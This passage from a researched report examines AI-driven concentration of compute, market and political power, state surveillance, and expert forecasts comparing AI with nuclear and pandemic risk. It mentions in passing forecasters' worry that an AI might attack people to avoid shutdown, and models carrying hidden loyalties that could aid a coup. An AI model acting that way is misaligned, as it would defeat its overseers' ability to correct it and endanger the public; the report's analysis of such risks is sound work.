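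Long-term unemployment is another useful measure because it separates people who are between jobs from people whom employers no longer want. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) finds that the rate has been stable since August 2025. But in most age and education groups, the share of unemployed people who have been looking for work for at least six months is higher than it was before the pandemic. Graduates are still less likely than others to have been looking that long, though the gap is shrinking.

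## Evidence on the concentration of economic and political power

When firms need fewer workers, those workers lose bargaining power, but employment data can't show who gains it. Market data can show part of this, including who owns the computing power, who sells the chips, whose models people use and who makes the profit. A large market share gives a company power over its customers only if they would struggle to leave, so it also matters how quickly a firm or a ministry could change supplier. Other evidence, on political power, includes who decides what a model will refuse to do and whether governments use AI against their opponents.

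### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how many AI chips each large company owns, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip. By its count, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to an article on longform.social that reports Epoch's figures.

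Chinese companies together owned just over 5%. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power they rent abroad, but Epoch doubts that the number of smuggled chips is anywhere near the millions needed to close the gap.

The companies that build the best-known models mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. These figures are rough, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together, the five used about 30% of the world total. Much of the rest runs advertising systems and other companies' software.

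OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic gets most of its computing power from Google and Amazon, and Google sells a rival chatbot.

### Why size alone is not power

Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to late October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres supplied $107.6 billion of it. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) adds that net income was $65.3 billion and the gross margin 74.8%, so production costs took only about $25 of every $100 in sales. The margin is better evidence of power than the revenue, since a supermarket chain can have enormous sales and hardly any power over prices. A company with a margin as high as Nvidia's probably has few close competitors.

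Even so, Nvidia depends on a small group of buyers. The largest cloud companies paid it $60.1 billion that quarter, 56% of its data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Some of them also design their own chips, and Google's already provide most of its AI computing power. The US government restricts what Nvidia can sell to China, and Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no sales of data-centre computing equipment there.

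Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November was the largest on record. The Associated Press reported that the company sold about $81 billion of shares and that the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. Fortune reported that the shares fell below the offer price within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December. Those changes reflect what investors expected Anthropic to earn, since its power over its customers can't have changed that much in two weeks.

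Anthropic also can't grow without its suppliers. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that it has spread its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, which gives it some protection. But a contract for computing capacity is of little use until somebody builds the data centre and connects it to the grid.

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face is a much smaller transaction, but it may matter more for the concentration of power. People use Hugging Face to download models with public weights, which are one of the main checks on the big AI companies. If the sale goes through, the dominant chipmaker will own the platform where most people find these models. Developers could still move their files elsewhere, so the deal is worth watching but is not yet evidence of harm.

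### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Because shares are squared, a firm with 40% of the market adds 16 times as much to the score as a firm with 10%. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

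Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives shares of the $168 billion that businesses spent on cloud services between July and September, as estimated by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%:

26² + 19² + 16² = 676 + 361 + 256 = 1,293

Oracle and Alibaba (4% each), SpaceX (3%), and Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce (2% each) add 53 to the sum of squared shares. A dozen firms with about 1% each add another 12, which brings the total to about 1,360.

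The same sum for other markets gives very different results:

| Market | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of AI computing power, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | Google 25%, Microsoft 17%, Amazon 13%, Meta 11%, Oracle 5% | About 1,250 |
| Cloud services, third quarter of 2026 (Haranas) | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 |
| Visits to seven chatbot websites, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT 56.6%, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7% | About 3,970 |

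The chatbot row comes from Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), but other ways of counting give very different results. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share at only 46.4% at the end of May, which makes the index a little over 3,000. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a count that includes sessions in apps as well as on websites, and ChatGPT's share alone contributes more than 6,500 to that index. All three results are far above 1,800, so the market is highly concentrated by any of these counts, but they differ too much for any one to be quoted as the true figure.

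The index also depends on who counts as a single owner. AI computing power looks only moderately concentrated when measured by company. But if the US government could direct all five American companies, as it might in a war, their combined 71% would count as one share and the index would exceed 5,000. Because the index treats each market separately, it also doesn't show that Google is near the top of all three.

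Russia has about 45% of the world's nuclear warheads and the United States about 42%, by the Federation of American Scientists' count for 2025, which gives a concentration index of about 3,800. The index for chatbot visits is close to that, yet a person who dislikes ChatGPT can open a different website in seconds. The index measures how unequal the shares are, but not what the owner of a share can do to anyone else.

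### Falling shares, new entrants and cheaper models

Several of these figures show concentration falling. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to AI websites fell from about 76% in June 2025 to 53% in May 2026. Based on those figures, the index fell from roughly 5,900 to 3,700. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of the clicks that chatbots send to other websites also fell, from 84% to 77%.

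Most of the market share ChatGPT lost went to Google's Gemini. Similarweb attributes this to Google's existing products, such as its search engine and Android phones. A chatbot market with two large companies is more competitive than a market with one, but Google is also the largest owner of AI computing power.

In cloud services, the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). It has since fallen back to about 61%. Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time in 2026. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year, although its cloud sales rose by 39%, because the whole market grew faster. Synergy's chief analyst expects some consolidation, with many of the newcomers struggling to make a profit.

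Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cost of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell about 280-fold in two years. This is limited evidence of competition, because a monopolist can also cut prices when its costs collapse. Stronger evidence is that the lead in capability has passed back and forth between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and that the best models with public weights, which are Chinese, trail the leaders by only some months. A company that overcharged for last year's abilities would quickly lose customers to a model they could download for free, although they would still need chips to run it.

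The evidence for a lasting monopoly in models is weak. It is stronger for chips and computing power, where a newcomer needs factories or data centres and where the five big owners' share was still rising when Epoch last measured it.

### State surveillance and repression

Governments already use AI against their own citizens, and the best-documented cases involve narrow systems. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that police used in Xinjiang, the home of China's Uyghur minority. The app was connected to a central system that combined personal data and flagged people for investigation, for reasons as slight as using too much electricity or avoiding their front door. Police sent some of them to detention camps.

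*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that places which had bought more of it then had less unrest in conditions that would normally encourage protest. This is about as close as researchers have come to measuring whether AI helps a government stay in control. The study covers one country with a strong police force, so the same technology might reduce unrest much less elsewhere.

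There is less evidence on general-purpose AI. In October 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a tool to track the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people. The request does not show that the tool was built.

General-purpose AI could matter more than cameras because surveillance has always needed many people. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, plus a larger number of informants, to watch 16 million people. Software that can read every message and summarise the suspicious ones would remove much of the need for such staff and informants.

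Governments also shape the output of AI models. Since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and Chinese chatbots avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. In countries without such rules, the owner of a model mostly decides what it can produce, as became clear when Grok began bringing up South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

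The clearest test so far of who controls a model's uses was a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label more typically goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments.

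Courts disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, with the majority finding "ample support" for it and one judge dissenting.

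The government and Anthropic each had limited power over the other. The Pentagon couldn't make Anthropic change its terms. Trump allowed it up to six months to stop using Claude, which is a rough measure of how dependent it had become. Anthropic lost military contracts but still had a record stock market listing two months after the appeals ruling.

Competition weakened the effect of Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon almost at once. Some ChatGPT users left in protest, and Claude benefited in March, but Statcounter found that the "QuitGPT" wave had subsided by April.

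In 2025, the *Guardian* and its partners reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services. The *Guardian*'s sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

A developer's refusal therefore stops a government only if every other supplier that can do the job also refuses. This complicates the usual case for competition, because having several strong AI companies stops any one of them from dictating to a government but also lets the government find one that will do what it wants.

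### Nuclear technology and state control

No company had that sort of argument about the atomic bomb. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project, and in 1946 Congress made the government the sole owner of the country's fissile material, a monopoly that lasted until 1964. Private contractors ran many of the plants, but they couldn't sell what they made to anyone else and had no say over how it was used.

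Concentration also affects the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons differently. Most governments have tried for decades to limit the number of owners of nuclear weapons, because each new owner adds another chance of war or theft. Wide access to AI likewise adds to the risk of misuse, but a policy that copied nuclear non-proliferation would bring about the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor warn against.

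### What nobody can observe yet

Market shares and court cases provide little evidence about the most extreme claims, including the theory that AI could let a few people seize a state. No army can yet fight without its soldiers' cooperation, and no government gets most of its revenue from AI, so nobody has been able to observe what would happen if either changed.

The claim that a small lead in AI could compound into dominance is slightly easier to check. The first step is that AI speeds up a developer's own progress, which is supported by METR's finding that this has happened at Anthropic. One company would then have to pull steadily away from its rivals, but so far the leaders have stayed close. That could change within a year, or it may never change.

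Hidden loyalties are even harder to assess. Outsiders can search a model for them, but finding none might only mean that the search was poor. Until recently, AI could do hardly any of the work that a coup needs, so the fact that no coup has yet relied on it is not reassuring. A better warning sign would be a fall in the number of people who must cooperate before an army or police force can act, but governments keep most of that information secret.

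## Expert estimates of AI, nuclear and pandemic risk

When researchers can't observe a danger, they can ask informed people how likely they think it is. Expert elicitation is a structured way of doing this, and it has produced the most direct numerical comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and pathogens. Estimates for AI range from a small fraction of 1% to more than 20%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how catastrophe was defined.

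### How researchers collect and combine estimates

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone the range of responses and the reasons behind them, and each expert can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and later rounds let experts who misread a question correct themselves. A forecasting tournament adds prizes for accuracy and often lets participants argue in teams.

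Tournaments need a way to score forecasts. A common one is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. But a forecast can't be scored until the outcome is known, which will take decades for forecasts about 2100.

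The organisers also have to combine the answers. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. The Delphi study below reports means and the tournament reports medians, so their figures could differ even if the same people answered the same question.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. Nearly half worked at universities, and nine worked at leading AI companies.

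The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew well. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

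Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
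| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, or racing to release AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5% to 10% |

The intervals show how precisely the study measured the experts' average opinion, which could still be wrong.

Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigations: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Two of these, power centralisation and unemployment, are structural risks that company policies mostly leave out. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the persistence to economies of scale and to feedback between commercial and political power, which no safeguard on a model can remove. But competitive dynamics are also structural, and the experts in their study expected mitigations to cut that risk by more than half. The study deliberately kept its description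 of the mitigations short, so some experts may have imagined a modest reporting rule and others a strict licensing system.

The experts mostly agreed that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI were mainly responsible for acting, and that users and the public were the most vulnerable.

### A million deaths or $100 billion

The study assessed ten areas of harm, and a risk could be catastrophic in any of them. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like democracy or privacy.

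These thresholds differ greatly in severity. US agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that measure, a million deaths would be at least 100 times as bad as a $100 billion loss. The financial threshold is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some risks already caused more damage than that. They acknowledge that the levels may not match, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

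Losses from ordinary crime come close to the financial threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. At that rate, losses over five years would total about $105 billion. AI causes only some of these losses, but the figure excludes unreported crime and losses in other countries.

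Unemployment could also meet the threshold for a catastrophe. Assuming an average salary of $80,000, the 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing from the US economy would amount to $120 billion a year in lost pay. An expert who blamed AI for all of it and counted lost pay as a financial loss would have to conclude that the catastrophe had already happened. On that reading, an 11% chance looks far too low, so most of the experts must have had something worse in mind, though the published average doesn't show what.

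Environmental harm raises the same doubt. It is hard to imagine data centres devastating a continent before 2030, so some of the 34 experts who rated this risk may have been thinking of financial damage. The answer format could also have pushed low estimates up, because people who divide points among listed options tend to spread them too evenly. Even with mitigations, the experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

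The risks also overlap. An AI that helps a terrorist make a pathogen belongs in both the weapons and dangerous capabilities categories, and competitive dynamics are mainly a cause of other risks. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but if all 18 described the same event, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

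### From five years to one

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable" under most established risk frameworks. Study co-author Neil Thompson compares AI with nuclear power and aviation in a press release, *Preprint warns of catastrophic AI risks if no action is taken*.

Safety limits for reactors apply to a single year, so the 10% needs converting. If the risk is the same every year,

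yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.10)^(1/5) = 2.1%

Dividing by five gives 2%, which is close enough here but far off for larger risks. A constant risk is a doubtful assumption for AI, whose abilities grow from year to year.

The US limit for a large radioactive release is one in a million per reactor per year. If each of the world's roughly 400 reactors were exactly at that limit, the chance of a large release somewhere within five years would be about 0.2%. The AI figure is 50 times that. The AI risk per year seems to be about 21,000 times the limit for one reactor, but that ratio compares all the AI in the world with a single reactor.

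The two probabilities are also comparable only if they refer to the same outcome. The Fukushima accident cost Japan nearly $200 billion, so it would count as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale, even though it killed far fewer than a million people. Many smaller releases would fall below the scale's $100 billion threshold. The reactor limit is also a standard that engineers check using records of failed pumps and valves, whereas the 10% estimate is an average of opinions.

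The yearly figure is almost the same as the 2% risk at which, in Jones's model, society should not use AI at all. Equating the two would be a mistake, because his 2% was the risk of human extinction.

### AI, nuclear war and pathogens in one tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined a catastrophe much more strictly, as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within five years. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, and it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

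The table's AI estimates come from Hadshar, who wrote up those results with the Forecasting Research Institute. The nuclear weapons estimates come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen estimates come from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The totals come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
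|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A nuclear war could kill billions but spare people on remote islands and in much of the southern hemisphere. Which technology is more dangerous therefore depends partly on how much worse one considers extinction than a catastrophe. The experts, however, ranked AI first for both outcomes.

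The superforecasters' columns are better for comparing the technologies, because mostly the same people estimated each risk. In the experts' columns, about 30 AI specialists judged AI, 13 nuclear specialists judged nuclear weapons and only seven specialists in biological risk gave final estimates for pathogens. If people who study a danger tend to worry about it more, each expert figure is too high by an unknown amount. The pathogen estimates also came from a separate survey without discussion, because the organisers didn't want participants to share ideas for a deadly pathogen.

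Forecasters had more historical data for some dangers than for others. From past epidemics, they estimated that the chance of a pathogen killing over 1% of humanity within five years was about 0.3% a year, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. Most thought modern medicine had reduced this risk, and the median estimates for natural pathogens were 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among specialists.

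The risk of nuclear war is harder to estimate. Some forecasters counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki as one or two uses in 77 years, while others counted no catastrophes. One team noted that this choice alone could change an estimate tenfold. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smoke from burning cities would cause a nuclear winter severe enough to starve much of the world.

There was no such record for AI, so forecasters had to argue from theory. Sceptics pointed out that an AI would gain little from hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would fight back. More worried forecasters thought an AI might attack to avoid being shut down, and might need to succeed only once.

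Yet the two groups largely agreed on how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential disasters, and both gave AI the largest share. Someone can think nuclear war is more likely and still believe that work on AI is more underfunded.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.84 and 0.95. Answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

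Superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, while experts assigned 24.6%. This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because those estimates depended on how soon they expected powerful AI to arrive. When asked to assume that AI could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

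The experts could still be wrong about extinction. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so the experts aren't accurate forecasters in general. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Most importantly, people who did well on the short-run questions were just as worried about the long run as people who did badly.

Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk from AI was more accurate. An estimate of 3% implies a 97% chance of survival, and an estimate of 0.38% implies a 99.62% chance, so survival would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

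The organisers tried to get round this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. Their estimates are reassuring only if people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting disasters, and nobody knows whether they are. Hadshar notes that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom have discussed forecasts together for years.

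### Newer panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a regular survey that puts questions about AI to experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, it asked about a catastrophe on the tournament's scale. The median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improved:

| Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
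|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: by 2030 AI matches the best people at mental and physical work | 1% | 5% | 10% |

AI has already gone beyond the slow-progress scenario in mathematics and software, though it is far from matching people at physical work. In a rapid-progress scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI. Some experts said AI was becoming involved in every route to disaster.

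The panel also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave this a 62% chance, and superforecasters, who are usually less worried, gave it 70%. Both groups therefore think harm on this scale is more likely than not, and they disagree mostly about whether the harm could become enormous.

This question also provides a check on the Delphi study. Both groups thought that such an event, if it ever happened, had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031, so the 62% estimate implies about a 16% chance by then. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, although that usually required a million deaths or the same $100 billion. Their estimate should be no higher than 16%, because the event they were judging is harder to bring about. Part of the gap could come from the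 Delphi study's use of means and its inclusion of harm to rights and democracy, but its experts also seem to have been more pessimistic.

The panel's median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast is more useful than a score for "power centralisation" because readers can check it against an established index of democracy.

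Estimates of nuclear risk are no more consistent. In a 2024 study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Two years earlier, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 1.83% chance of a nuclear disaster about 80 times as deadly by 2050. The five extra years don't explain why the larger disaster got the higher estimate. The difference between 1% and 2% means very little when estimates are this small.

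### Who takes part and why they still disagree

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the tournament materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and money on offer for persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed especially sharply about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

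Some of the reasons may be mundane. Participants who commented on the tournament's announcement complained of slow written exchanges, hasty notes and a heavy workload. One reader noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

Temperament or general outlook probably affects these estimates too. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens, which is odd if each estimate reflects only the evidence about that danger.

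The organisers' choice of experts may have raised the estimates further, because neither the tournament nor the Delphi study used a random sample of people who know about AI. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long given priority to preventing human extinction. The Delphi study allowed experts to nominate themselves, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America.

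Large surveys of AI researchers have less of this problem, but each respondent gives the questions much less thought. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5%. Another group was asked about the chance of this happening because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first and so can't be more likely, which means at least some of these answers depended on the wording.

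### What the public thinks

Members of the public gave a 35% chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, about half the chance that specialists and superforecasters gave. The public was more pessimistic than experts about nuclear weapons. The college graduates whom the tournament's organisers surveyed gave a 10% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, compared with 8% among nuclear experts. Decades of films and news about nuclear war may have made that danger easier to picture.

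People also notice some AI failures much more than others. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, showed 960 Americans short scenarios based on real incidents. Most knew that a chatbot could invent facts, but they often overlooked problems that begin with the developer, such as how it collects data.

The public's estimates of extinction risk are even less reliable. When the tournament's organisers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities and should be less affected by the format, but the tournament didn't test them this way.
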